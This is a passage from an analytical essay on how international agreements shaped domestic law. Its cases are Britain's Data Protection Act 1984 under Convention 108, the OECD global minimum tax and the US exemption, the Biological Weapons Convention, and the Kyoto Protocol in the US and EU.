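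Opposition politicians were blunter. Lord Elwyn-Jones, a former Labour Lord Chancellor, said the Convention had "presented a pistol to the Government's head". Gerald Kaufman, Labour's home affairs spokesman, claimed that without it the government would never have introduced a bill. Both wanted a stronger law and had reason to belittle the government's motives. But the governing party made much the same economic argument to its supporters. A Conservative Research Department briefing note, *The Data Protection Bill* (1983), warned that companies would move abroad if other countries refused to send data to Britain.

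### How the Act differed from the Convention

The Act followed the Convention closely on the basic principles but not on how to enforce them:

| Subject | Convention 108 | Data Protection Act 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic principles | Fair collection, specified purposes, accuracy, security | Eight principles, partly in the same words |
| Paper files | Optional | Left out |
| Data on race, beliefs, health, sexual life or convictions | Domestic law must provide appropriate safeguards | Ministers could add safeguards by order, but never did |
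| Finding out who holds a file | Required, by any method | Public register, with criminal penalties for not registering |
| Supervision | Each state names an authority to deal with the others | Independent registrar, with appeals to a tribunal |
| Compensation | Left to each state | Available for damage from inaccurate, lost or wrongly disclosed data |
| Exports of data | Generally free between parties | Registrar could ban some transfers, mainly to countries outside the Convention |

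The Convention and the Act both require data to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive" for its purpose. Whitelaw told MPs that the bill had taken its eight principles from the Convention, but he and Hailsham also traced the principles to the Younger committee. Both claims can be true, because Younger reported before the Council of Europe adopted the resolutions on which the Convention built. Britain had therefore contributed ideas to the Convention without first putting Younger's principles into its own law.

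The government kept several parts of the law to a minimum. It left out paper files because it thought regulating them would require a huge bureaucracy, and it rejected the data protection authority and binding codes that Lindop had proposed. Kaufman argued that the Convention required such an authority, but the Council of Europe's explanatory report says a state need only name a body to deal with the other parties to the Convention. McBride concluded that the Act was at most an attempt to do the minimum.

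Whitelaw denied this, pointing out that the exemptions for police and tax records were narrower than the Convention allowed. But the first bill also let officials withhold data used for immigration control, which the Convention does not list among its permitted exceptions. Elwyn-Jones argued that this could put Britain in breach. The government later dropped the exemption, although Brittan said it had done so for the sake of race relations and did not accept the criticisms. Whatever the government's reason, opponents were able to check the bill against the treaty.

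The public register was Britain's main addition, and businesses complained that it covered too many of them. The Home Office estimated that about 80,000 computer systems held personal data, while other estimates ran to half a million. The government responded to the complaints by exempting most payroll and accounting records from the second bill. Brittan defended the register by saying that it was hard to see how Britain could meet the Convention's requirements without it. But the explanatory report describes countries that had no public index and instead required organisations to identify themselves when someone asked. Ministers can cite a treaty to justify domestic choices that it does not require, so some provisions of an implementing act may not be effects of the treaty.

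The Act took effect in stages. In October 1985 the government said it expected to ratify the Convention in August 1987, so that it would bind Britain from 1 December, when the whole Act would be enforceable (Hansard (1985)). The government kept to this timetable. Britain had signed the Convention without a data protection law, passed the law three years later, and accepted the Convention's duties only once people could use their new rights in court.

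### Trade, the treaty and public demand

Domestic demand for privacy had produced two major inquiries and several private members' bills, but no general law. Most voters seem to have cared little, and Raison said no constituent had raised the subject with him in twelve years as an MP. If public demand had been the main cause, the Act would probably have looked more like Lindop's proposals. A Labour government might eventually have passed such a law, though the last one lost office five months after publishing Lindop's report.

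The threat to trade was probably the main reason the government acted. Firms were complaining about it before the Convention opened for signature, and ministers raised it in every major debate. The threat worked even though almost nobody had lost access to any data. In June 1980 the government told the Lords it had no evidence that European laws had yet shut Britain out (Hansard 1980). This case, like that of the FATF's grey list, suggests that governments may change their laws to avoid losses that nobody has measured.

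Without the Convention, Britain would have had to satisfy seven different national laws, with no assurance that any statute it passed would be good enough. The Convention gave countries one set of principles to adopt and a promise that data would generally flow freely to those that did. It also let the government protect trade without accepting Lindop's more expensive scheme.

Some countries took years to legislate after signing the Convention. Italy signed in 1983 but had no general data protection law until the end of 1996, after a 1995 European Union directive had required one.

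The Convention came before Britain's domestic law, but Sweden, West Germany and France already had data protection laws when they negotiated it. Those laws made the threat to British trade credible, and the Convention could have worked without Britain. The case shows how states with rules can get a large economy without them to join an agreement, but it is weak evidence of whether the leading states would have accepted a treaty before regulating at home.

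The United States, then the world's largest computer producer, faced similar pressure but never joined the Convention, though it sent an observer to the negotiations and endorsed the OECD guidelines. The European Union's highest court struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States in 2015 and again in 2020. Neither ruling led Congress to pass a general privacy law for companies. Instead, European and American officials negotiated replacements.

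## The global minimum tax on large companies

The United States never joined Convention 108, but it helped to write the agreement on a global minimum tax. Congress then failed to pass the law the agreement called for. After dozens of other governments had passed such laws, the US government demanded and got an exemption for American companies.

In October 2021, members of a tax forum run by the OECD agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. By early November, 137 countries and territories had signed up. They wanted to curb profit shifting. A drug company, for example, can move its patents to a subsidiary in a country with no profits tax and have its other subsidiaries pay large royalties to use them. The royalties reduce taxable profit in the countries where the company sells its drugs, and they aren't taxed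 in the country where they are received. Governments had competed for such profits for decades by cutting their tax rates, and a government that raised its rate alone risked losing companies to other countries.

### An American tax as the prototype

The United States passed the first tax of this kind in 2017. It made American companies pay a minimum rate on the profits of their foreign subsidiaries. Germany and France proposed an international version the following year. Talks on it made little progress until 2021, when the Biden administration backed a minimum rate of 15%.

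The agreed version is stricter than the American one. *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, a brief by Milin and Georges for an American group that campaigns against tax havens, gives an example. A company earns $100 in each of two countries, and pays $20 of tax in one and nothing in the other. The American method adds the two countries together, so the company has paid $20 on $200, or 10%, and at a minimum rate of 15% it owes another $10. The international method treats each country separately, so the company owes the full $15 on its untaxed profit.

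The actual American rate is also lower, at 12.6 to 14% since a 2025 reform. But the American tax covers multinationals of any size, while the international one covers only groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million.

The OECD's *Statement on a Two-Pillar Solution to Address the Tax Challenges* (2021) left the hardest question about the leading state for later. It promised only to consider how the American tax would coexist with the new rules.

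### Why a country gains by taxing first

The minimum tax is soft law with the status of a "common approach". No member has to adopt the rules, but a member that does must follow the agreed design. Every member, including those that never adopt the rules, also accepts that others may apply them to its companies.

Suppose a subsidiary earns €100 million in a country with no profits tax. At 15%, that leaves €15 million uncollected. Who may collect it depends on which countries have passed a law:

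| Countries with a law | Who collects the €15 million |
|---|---|
| The host country, where the subsidiary operates | The host country |
| The parent company's country, but not the host | The parent's country |
| Neither of these, but other countries where the group operates | Those countries, which divide it among themselves |
| None | Nobody |

The company pays €15 million in every row but the last. Once enough other countries have minimum tax laws, the host country can no longer attract the company by leaving its profits untaxed. It can either collect the tax or let another country collect it. Fair Tax Mark's *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking* describes dozens of countries hurrying to pass a host-country tax so that they would have the first claim on the money.

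The law in the third row, the undertaxed profits rule, is the backstop. A country applies it by refusing tax deductions to the group's companies in its territory, or by making an equivalent adjustment, until it has collected its share. Countries divide the total according to how much of the group's staff and property each one has. Without the backstop, a multinational could escape the minimum tax by moving its headquarters to a country that doesn't have one.

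The tax is slightly lower in practice because the rules exempt some profit from real local activity. If the subsidiary pays its staff €20 million and owns buildings and machinery worth €50 million, the initial allowance of 10% of payroll and 8% of assets exempts €6 million of profit, and the tax falls to €14.1 million. Both percentages drop to 5% over ten years, which would raise the tax to about €14.5 million. Countries can therefore still use low taxes to compete for factories, but much less to attract profits that involve little local activity.

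Taiwan has no minimum tax of this kind, and its case shows how a country can lose revenue by staying out. 中央社's *全球最低稅負制首年申報落幕 資誠：企業應及早建立長期合規能力* (2026) reports an estimate by the accounting firm PwC Taiwan that 165 of the 174 Taiwanese groups large enough to fall under the rules have subsidiaries in countries with a parent-country tax or a backstop. Some large companies have reported top-up taxes of more than NT$10 billion (about $300 million). A former head of Taiwan's tax administration, now at PwC, said that the tax would not disappear and other countries would simply take it. PwC sells advice on the tax, but its point follows from the rules.

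This market-access pressure is more precise than the pressure from the FATF's grey list, because a government that stays outside the minimum tax can use company accounts to estimate the revenue it loses. But the pressure works only after several large economies have legislated. If no other country has such a law, a host country that taxes first may lose the company.

### From model rules to national laws

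The 2021 statement described the parent-country tax and the backstop. That December, the forum published detailed model rules, which added the host-country tax and gave host countries first claim on the revenue. Legislatures could copy these rules almost directly.

The European Union provided much of the critical mass the tax needed. EU tax laws require unanimous agreement among members, and Poland and then Hungary blocked a directive during 2022. It passed that December, when Hungary gave way as part of a wider bargain over European funds and aid to Ukraine. Business Standard reported soon afterwards that the directive would apply from the end of 2023. South Korea also passed its own law in December 2022, and Japan and Britain followed in 2023.

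The first taxes took effect in January 2024, a year later than the negotiators had planned. Companies had until 30 June 2026 to file their first returns.

Low-tax countries then found they could profit from the rules. According to *The Global Minimum Tax, Investment Incentives and Asymmetric Tax Competition* (2024), Ireland, Hungary, Bulgaria and the United Arab Emirates kept their ordinary rates below 15% and charged only large multinationals a top-up tax. Ireland had resisted the agreement until days before it was concluded. It now expects the top-up tax to raise €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

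Bermuda had no general tax on company profits before the agreement. In 2025 it introduced a 15% tax on the profits of large multinationals. In *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, Speck (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Bermuda, Guernsey and Jersey expect windfalls, despite earlier fears that companies would leave. Speck also asks whether such places will start a new competition for multinationals through tax incentives and looser regulation.

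Kenya is an even better test of the incentive because it was one of four forum members that refused to join the 2021 agreement, yet it later passed a host-country tax. The OECD recognised that tax in May 2026, along with those of the Bahamas, Kuwait and Oman, according to EY (2026).

Counts of the countries with laws vary:

| Source | Date | Count |
|---|---|---|
| CBA Newsroom's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026) | January 2026 | More than 65 had begun to implement the agreement |
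| Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses* | July 2026 | More than 60 had implemented the rules |
| Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* | August 2026 | About 55 had started |

The OECD's register is shorter, with 46 host-country taxes and 44 parent-country taxes in January 2026, according to IBFD's *OECD Issues Tax Report to G20 Finance Ministers, Central Bank Governors*. It leaves out any law that has not completed a provisional check, which starts with the government certifying its own law, according to the OECD's *Central record of legislation with transitional qualified status*. On any of these counts, fewer than half of the forum's 147 members have passed such a law. China and India backed the agreement but had not passed one by mid-2025.

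It is too early to say how well governments enforce the tax. CNN Indonesia's *DJP Catat 22 Ribu Wajib Pajak Masuk Cakupan Pajak Minimum Global* (2026) reports that Indonesia's tax office has identified 22,662 taxpayers that appear to fall under the rules, and that only 25% had complied by October 2026. Companies in a PwC Taiwan survey rated the pain of the first filing at 8.3 out of 10 and complained that countries had different filing requirements. The OECD planned to start full reviews of national laws in the second half of 2026.

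For most countries, though, the agreement clearly came first. Many already had narrower rules against shifting profits to foreign subsidiaries, but only the United States had a general minimum tax on foreign profits. The European directive follows the model rules closely, and Bermuda would have been very unlikely to tax company profits at exactly 15% without them.

### What the tax raised in its first year

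The OECD estimated in July 2026 that the tax brought in €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, or 2.4 to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax revenue. Its economists compared companies just above the €750 million threshold with similar companies just below it, which are exempt. They found that effective tax rates rose among the companies above the threshold, with no statistically significant fall in investment or employment.

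Michel, of the libertarian Cato Institute, is unimpressed. In 2023 the OECD predicted that the tax would raise global corporate tax revenue by 9%, so the first-year result is about a third of the forecast, or closer to half in dollars. He also thinks one year is too short to detect lost investment. The study found that effective tax rates rose by 1.7 percentage points. Using other researchers' estimates of how companies respond to tax, he calculates that this would eventually reduce investment by about 8%.

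Michel's most relevant objection is that the agreement was unnecessary. The largest and most certain increases in tax rates were among companies whose home country had adopted the parent-country tax, and any government could have passed such a tax alone, as the United States did in 2017. This is a version of the case for regulating at home first. But no other government followed the American example in the four years before the agreement, probably because each feared burdening its own multinationals. Michel shows that these laws can work without an agreement, but he does not explain why dozens of legislatures would have passed them without one.

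### How the United States won an exemption

In November 2021 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have brought the American tax closer to the agreement by applying it country by country, but the Senate did not pass it. In 2022 Congress created a different 15% minimum tax on the profits that the largest corporations report to shareholders, but this tax did not follow the model rules.

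Other countries' laws could therefore raise American companies' taxes. If an American group earned untaxed profits in a haven with no top-up tax, countries with a backstop could collect the missing tax. They could even do so for profits earned in the United States, where research tax credits can push a company's effective rate below 15%. A temporary rule shielded the profits a group earned in its home country if the headline rate there was at least 20%, as it was in the United States, but the rule was due to end in 2026.

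Many Republicans saw the backstop as a way for foreign governments to tax American profits and cancel tax breaks that Congress had granted. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared by order that the agreement had "no force or effect" in the United States (Albany Advertiser, *Global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries*). He also promised to retaliate against countries that taxed American companies under it (Insurance Journal, *G7 Agrees to Avoid Higher Taxes for US and UK Companies*, 2025).

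In May the House approved a budget bill containing the retaliatory tax, known as section 899. It would have raised American tax rates by 5 percentage points a year, up to a maximum of 20, on investors and companies from countries with a backstop or certain other taxes. British businesses with American operations told their government they were worried.

On 28 June 2025, the other G7 countries accepted in a joint statement that groups with an American parent would be fully exempt from the parent-country tax and the backstop, on both domestic and foreign profits (G7, 2025). The G7 called the removal of section 899 "crucial to this overall understanding". The budget bill became law without the section six days later.

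All 147 members of the forum accepted the exemption on 5 January 2026 as part of a "side-by-side" package. Governments then had to loosen laws they had recently passed. In *International agreement on the Global Minimum Tax system* (2026), HM Treasury promised to put the package into the next Finance Bill, effective from 1 January 2026. The Government of Liechtenstein, which had taxed large groups under the model rules since 2024, prepared similar changes. Milin and Georges warn that some constitutions may forbid backdated tax changes, so a few American companies may still have to pay for part of 2026.

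The United States had the minimum tax standard itself rewritten after its partners had spent years legislating for it, whereas its delay on Basel III left the agreed standard intact. It could do this because foreign companies and investors wanted access to the American market more than foreign treasuries wanted the extra tax.

### What American companies still owe

The exemption does not cover host-country taxes. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) states that every multinational group still has to pay them. If an American company's subsidiary earns €100 million in Bermuda, Bermuda can still collect its 15%. Members also promised to credit these taxes like other foreign income taxes, so a company can often subtract them from what it owes at home.

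The exemption matters when the host country has no such tax. Before the exemption, other countries could have collected the missing €15 million. Now only the United States may do so, and its method adds a company's foreign profits together. Suppose an American company earns $100 in a country that takes $30 in tax and another $100 in a tax haven that takes nothing. The company has paid 15% on average, so it would owe the United States nothing more even at a 15% rate, and the profits in the haven would remain untaxed.

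This weakens the host country's incentive to legislate. A haven that mainly serves American companies could repeal its top-up tax without the money automatically going to another treasury, and it might attract more business by doing so. The negotiators saw this risk and agreed to complete a review by 2029 of whether profits are moving to low-tax countries without a host-country tax, and whether companies are moving their headquarters to gain the exemption. They promised to address any substantial risks but did not say how.

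The package also sets conditions for keeping the exemption. According to Milin and Georges, the United States could lose it by cutting its corporate tax rate below 20% or repealing its domestic minimum tax. They doubt that the current American system keeps companies' rates above 15%, and think the negotiators designed the criteria to fit existing American law. The United States is still the only country with the full exemption, though others may apply for it in 2027 and 2028.

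### A workable compromise or a hollowed-out standard

In OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026), Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, called the package a landmark decision. The European Commission welcomed it for stabilising the system and protecting the minimum tax, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission welcomes OECD agreement on a global minimum tax package*. G7 finance ministers endorsed it again in May 2026. Supporters can argue that the realistic alternative was a trade conflict, which might have led other governments to abandon their laws.

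Critics say the minimum tax now leaves out many of the most powerful multinationals. According to RegFollower, they believe the package gives up billions in revenue and shifts momentum for tax reform to the United Nations, where governments are negotiating a separate tax convention. Milin and Georges object to a new allowance for tax incentives tied to spending or production because they expect it to favour rich countries with high wages and large factories. They still prefer the package to American retaliation or the collapse of the tax.

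Republican tax leaders in Congress praised the deal as a reversal of Democratic policy but said they would watch how other countries carried it out, according to Grant Thornton's *Taxwriters cheer OECD Pillar 2 deal but will watch implementation*. When finance ministers from the G20 group of large economies later met in April 2026 under an American presidency, the chair's statement did not mention international tax.

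In July, OECD (2026) estimated that, with the exemption in place, the tax would eventually raise global corporate tax revenue by 3.2 to 5.4% a year and reduce profit shifting by 23 to 45%. In 2024 the OECD had expected a revenue gain of 6.5 to 8.1%. The exemption cannot explain the whole difference, because the OECD also used newer data and a revised model. The expected effect is still too large to call the standard hollow.

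The more serious damage is to the backstop, which made it costly to stay out of the agreement. It still works against countries such as Taiwan, but no longer against the leading state. So far most host countries have kept their taxes because they raise money, and they may keep them even with a weaker backstop. By the 2029 review, several years of tax returns will be available to test this.

The same 2021 statement contained a much less successful plan to let countries tax part of the profits that the very largest companies make from local customers, even where the companies have no offices. This needed a treaty, which governments were supposed to sign in 2022. The draft the OECD published in 2023 could not take effect without American ratification, because it required the approval of countries hosting most of the companies concerned. No country could gain by legislating first, and the treaty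 never opened for signature. In October 2026, members of the forum were still asking the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

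## Agreements that domestic law followed late or never

The Basel accords, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the FATF recommendations and Convention 108 show that an agreement can come before domestic law in many countries. They don't show how often this happens, because a list of agreements that changed national law leaves out failures such as the plan to tax the largest companies where their customers live.

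### Why successes alone mislead

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) illustrates the problem with research on economic growth. Scholars who wanted to know why some developing countries grew quickly often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control over workers and trade unions, so many scholars concluded that this control helped growth. Geddes scored a much larger group of developing countries on the same scale, including slow-growing ones, and found that the slow-growing countries repressed their workers just as often. By her account, a researcher who studies only successes collects half the necessary information, because the failures may share the same features.

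Looking only at treaties that domestic law followed can make a factor look like a cause even when law follows just as often without it. Suppose governments sign 100 agreements and domestic law follows 20 of them. If 16 of those 20 involved market-access pressure, the pressure looks like the cause. But if 64 of the other 80 also involved it, law followed one in five agreements whether or not there was pressure.

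Adding a few famous failures to a list of successes still doesn't produce a success rate, because the failures weren't picked at random. Statistical studies of many treaties are better suited to estimating one. Failures are more useful when they can be compared with similar cases. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans a related kind of weapon, does. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change allows a comparison between the United States and the European Union, where it had opposite results.

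### The Biological Weapons Convention in Britain and America

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Its Article IV, reproduced in UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, requires each party to "take any necessary measures" to prevent these activities on its territory. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it does not explicitly require parties to make them crimes. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

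Britain passed its act implementing the Biological Weapons Convention in February 1974, a year before it ratified the treaty. The United States ratified in March 1975 but did not pass an implementing act until May 1990. In the debate that month, printed in the Congressional Record (1990), the bill's House sponsor, Robert Kastenmeier, said that a 1973 bill had stalled because ratification was late, and that Congress ran out of time in 1980. The Reagan administration then argued that existing laws on subjects such as arms exports, hazardous materials and pesticides already controlled some biological weapons activity. Kastenmeier replied that none of them stopped a citizen from making a biological weapon.

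Hardly anyone opposed the bill. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in November 1989, the first time either chamber had endorsed the idea, according to its sponsor (Kohl 1989). An executive at Monsanto, a large chemical and agricultural company, supported it in written testimony. The bill was probably late because waiting did little harm. The Convention had no inspectors, so the delay did not keep any out, as the later American delay on the chemical treaty did.

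The biologist Joshua Lederberg also supported the bill, but warned, correctly, that it is difficult to turn duties between states into rules for individuals (Lederberg, 1989). Congress's *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* let officials seize dangerous material that had no apparent peaceful purpose, but made possessing a biological agent a crime only if it was "for use as a weapon". In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with white supremacist links, ordered plague bacteria by post and kept them in the glove compartment of his car. He had broken no law by possessing them, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for misusing a laboratory registration number. Congress closed this gap in October 2001, weeks after someone began posting anthrax to journalists and senators and 26 years after the United States became a party to the Convention.

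### The secret Soviet programme

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on the same day in 1972 and ratified it on the same day in 1975. Between those dates, the Soviet government began greatly expanding its biological weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Western governments began to learn the programme's scale in 1989, when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

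A criminal statute would have made no difference, because the government that enforced the law also ran the programme. The United States, by contrast, had no implementing act for 15 years, but it had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stockpile before it ratified. Comparing the two countries' statutes would not have shown which one had given up its weapons.

Inspectors might have made the Soviet programme harder to hide, but biological weapons are difficult to find. The equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a government can destroy its stock and quickly grow more. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had much wider powers in Iraq than any arms control treaty gives, yet Iraq denied until 1995 that it had made biological weapons.

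Talks on adding a verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft. Disputes over verification and commercial secrets had held them up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Biological Weapons*. American drug companies opposed routine visits to their plants, whereas chemical manufacturers had helped design the inspections they would face under the Chemical Weapons Convention. UNIDIR (2022), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observes that some governments accept the need for such a system almost on faith, and questions whether the case for it is so obvious.

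### National laws on biological weapons today

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts 190 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, the Convention's support unit has four staff and a budget of about $2.1 million a year, compared with roughly $94 million for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The unit does not rate national laws. In 1991 the parties agreed to declare their legislation to one another in a set of annual reports, but the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* notes that the vast majority have consistently failed to submit them.

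In 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 ordered states to keep such weapons from terrorists. UNICRI's *UNSCR 1540 Compass* (2024), a United Nations journal, reports that a 2022 review found 74% of the required laws and enforcement measures on biological weapons in place, about 9% more than in 2016. This is a share of measures, not of countries with a complete law, so it is not directly comparable with the count of countries with chemical weapons laws in OPCW (2025).

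Much of this legislation owes more to fear of terrorism than to the Convention. In a 2023 study, *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention*, Barry de Vries found a clear increase in criminal laws on biological weapons since 2004. Most of the new ones are counter-terrorism laws, and many cover less than the Convention does. The Seychelles' definition of terrorism, for example, covers releasing a biological agent, while Nigeria's also covers making, possessing and researching biological weapons.

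CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025), a report on talks to strengthen the Convention, attributes the remaining gaps to causes such as competition for parliamentary time and too little money for enforcement. It adds that states have less incentive to maintain their national rules when they face no inspections. The talks have made little progress, and in December 2025 the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) could not adopt its own programme of work.

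### Kyoto in the United States

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, which cost most companies almost nothing, the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 would have affected nearly every business that used coal, oil or gas. Industrialised countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. The American target was a 7% cut, and the European Union's was 8%. Developing countries had no limits.

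The Senate had objected five months before negotiators finished the text. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records a vote of 95 to 0, with five senators not voting, for a resolution with two conditions. It said the United States should not sign an agreement that limited its emissions unless developing countries also accepted new commitments, and should not sign one that would seriously harm its economy. The resolution was not binding, and some of the 95 wanted a climate treaty. But American negotiators knew they were unlikely to meet the first condition. A senator's speech later that year describes a briefing in which the chief negotiator, Tim Wirth, said that developing countries would very probably stay out. The senator predicted that this would defeat the treaty.

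The Clinton administration signed the Protocol in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001. The Competitive Enterprise Institute campaigned against Kyoto, and its *Global Warming Resolution Marks 10th Anniversary* (2007) argued that the Protocol failed both conditions. It certainly failed the first, but whether it failed the second depended on disputed forecasts. Clinton's economists expected a cost of about 0.1% of GDP, assuming that American companies could buy cheap emission cuts abroad. The government's Energy Information Administration estimated that the cost in 2010 would be roughly 1 to 4% of GDP, depending on how much of the cut took place at home.

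Telling the United States to regulate at home first would not have helped, because it had already tried. In 1993 the House passed Clinton's proposed tax on the energy content of fuels, but opposition in the Senate blocked it.

### Kyoto in the European Union

The European Union had also failed to pass a tax on carbon and energy. The European Commission proposed one in 1992, but it never won the unanimous support it needed from member governments. The Union ratified the Kyoto Protocol in May 2002, and in October 2003 it adopted a directive that instead created a market in emission permits for power stations and factories. As an environmental measure, the directive needed only a qualified majority of governments and the approval of the European Parliament, so no single government could block it.

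Trading began in January 2005. Governments gave each plant allowances, each permitting it to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. A power station that emitted 1 million tonnes but held 900,000 allowances had to buy another 100,000 from companies with some to spare. If it did not, it paid a fine of €40 for each missing tonne, later raised to €100, and still had to obtain the allowances.

Emissions trading was an American idea. The United States created a market in permits for sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, in 1990, and its negotiators insisted on emissions trading at Kyoto despite European resistance. The European Union later used the American approach to carry out the Kyoto treaty, which the United States had abandoned.

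The directive states that it is meant to help meet the Kyoto commitments, and the failure of the earlier tax suggests that a binding target made a difference. But European governments had already promised in 1990 to stabilise their emissions, and they adopted the directive before it was clear that enough countries would ratify the Protocol for it to take effect. They would probably have passed some climate law without the Protocol, though perhaps a later or weaker one.

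### Why the outcomes differed

The American target was much harder to meet than the European one. By 2000 American emissions had risen to about 14% above their 1990 level, while European emissions had fallen by about 3.5%. To meet their targets, the United States would have had to cut emissions by about 18% from 2000 levels, and the European Union by about 5%. Europe's advantage was partly luck, since East German industry had collapsed after reunification and British power companies had switched from coal to cheaper gas. The directive also spared companies much of the early cost, because governments had to give away at least 95% of the first allowances.

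American senators complained most about competitors in China, India and other countries without limits. European companies faced the same competitors, and after 2001 they faced American ones too, so the exemption alone cannot explain why Europe ratified and the United States did not. It probably mattered less in Europe because the required cuts were smaller and European countries traded mostly with one another, under the same treaty.

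The approval rules also differed. Under the Senate's two-thirds rule, 34 senators could block American ratification. All 15 national parliaments in the European Union had to ratify, but European governments usually control a majority in parliament, and in 1998 they had divided the common target to suit each country. Germany accepted a cut of 21%, while Portugal could increase its emissions by 27%.

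I doubt that the two-thirds rule decided the American outcome, because supporters of climate limits lacked even a simple majority in the Senate. In October 2003, the month the European Union adopted its directive, the Senate voted 55 to 43 against a domestic emissions trading bill much milder than Kyoto.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, although the United States, its largest trading partner, had left the treaty. In 2007 opposition parties passed an act requiring the government to plan how it would meet its Kyoto target. The government argued that compliance would damage the economy and published a plan that would miss the target, and a court declined to intervene. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011.

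### What would have helped

All of these governments signed, so a signature alone predicts very little. Regulating at home first would have solved only one of the problems. The United States spent 15 years in the biological weapons treaty without a domestic act, though almost nobody in Congress objected to the act. It would have avoided that gap by passing the act before ratifying, as Britain did. In the Soviet case, other countries had no way to check what the government was doing. With Kyoto, American legislators would not accept the cost of cutting emissions, either in a treaty or in a domestic bill.

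## What the successful cases have in common

American legislators refused to limit greenhouse gases by treaty or by domestic law. They did open private chemical plants to foreign inspectors, which they would never have done without a treaty. The table below compares the cases. Each lag runs from the day a treaty opened for signature, or a body adopted a non-binding standard, to the day a state passed its law or issued its rule.

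| Agreement | Pattern | Prototype rule | Years to law in main states | Who enforced it | Industry's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Accord, 1988 | Small group of leading states first | American and British capital rules | Under 1 (United States, Japan); about 1½ (European Community) | Bank supervisors | American banks wanted rivals to face the same rule | Over 100 countries adopted a version, some loosely |
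| Final part of Basel III, 2017 | Small group of leading states first | Earlier Basel rules | Almost 9 so far (United States) | Bank supervisors | American banks opposed the 2023 proposal | American rule unfinished; others delayed theirs |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Agreement before any similar rule | None for inspecting civilian plants | 3¼ (Britain); 5¾ (United States) | National authorities and international inspectors | American chemical makers in favour | 130 of 193 parties have the basic laws |
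| FATF recommendations, 1990 | Agreement spread a prototype | American law of 1986 | Earlier law in five founders; 1 to 3 (Japan, Germany, Austria) | National authorities, under threat of public listing | Most banks against American-style reporting | Laws almost everywhere, with weak results |
| Convention 108, 1981 | Agreement spread prototypes | Swedish, West German and French laws | 3½ (Britain); almost 16 (Italy) | National data protection authorities | British exporters and computer firms in favour | Britain legislated; the United States stayed out |
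| Global minimum tax, 2021 | Agreement spread a prototype | American tax of 2017 | 1 to 2 (European Union, South Korea, Japan, Britain) | Tax offices, including those of other countries | Little demand from the companies affected | About 55 to 65 countries legislated; American groups largely exempt |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Agreement before any similar rule | None | 2 (Britain); 18 (United States) | National police, with no inspectors | Few objections to the ban; drug companies opposed inspections | Late laws and a secret Soviet programme |
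| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Agreement before any similar limit | American permit market for sulphur dioxide, as a method only | About 5½ (European Union); never (United States) | European governments, with fines | Much of American industry against | European permit market; American rejection |

Britain legislated faster than the United States on the two weapons treaties and the minimum tax. A British government usually controls Parliament, while an American president often faces a Congress with other priorities. Soft law was quick in 1988 and 2021, but very slow for the final part of Basel III.

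### Leading states, prototypes and industry

Two willing governments, the United States and Britain, were enough to start work on the Basel Accord. Blom (2009), in *Governance pattern and market structure*, reports that most members of the Basel Committee showed little interest in the first American proposal, which one insider said they "greeted with a yawn". The Bank of England was more receptive. It had weighted assets by risk since 1980, and it supervised London, where the number of foreign banks had risen from 181 in 1970 to 482 in 1985, compared with 326 in New York.

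The minimum tax fits less well with the idea that leading states must be willing. The United States helped design it and then failed to adopt it, but other large economies went ahead because each could collect tax that a non-member left uncollected. The companion plan to tax the largest companies where their customers live could not take effect without American ratification, and it stalled. An agreement therefore needs willing governments with enough combined market power, but it doesn't need every leading state unless its terms or purpose make one indispensable. A weapons ban, for instance, achieves much less if one large military ignores it.

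A prototype gives negotiators a rule that someone has already tried. The FATF could draw on American criminal law and Swiss customer checks, and Convention 108 on several national privacy laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention had no such model for civilian plants, but governments partly compensated by holding trial inspections before they settled the text.

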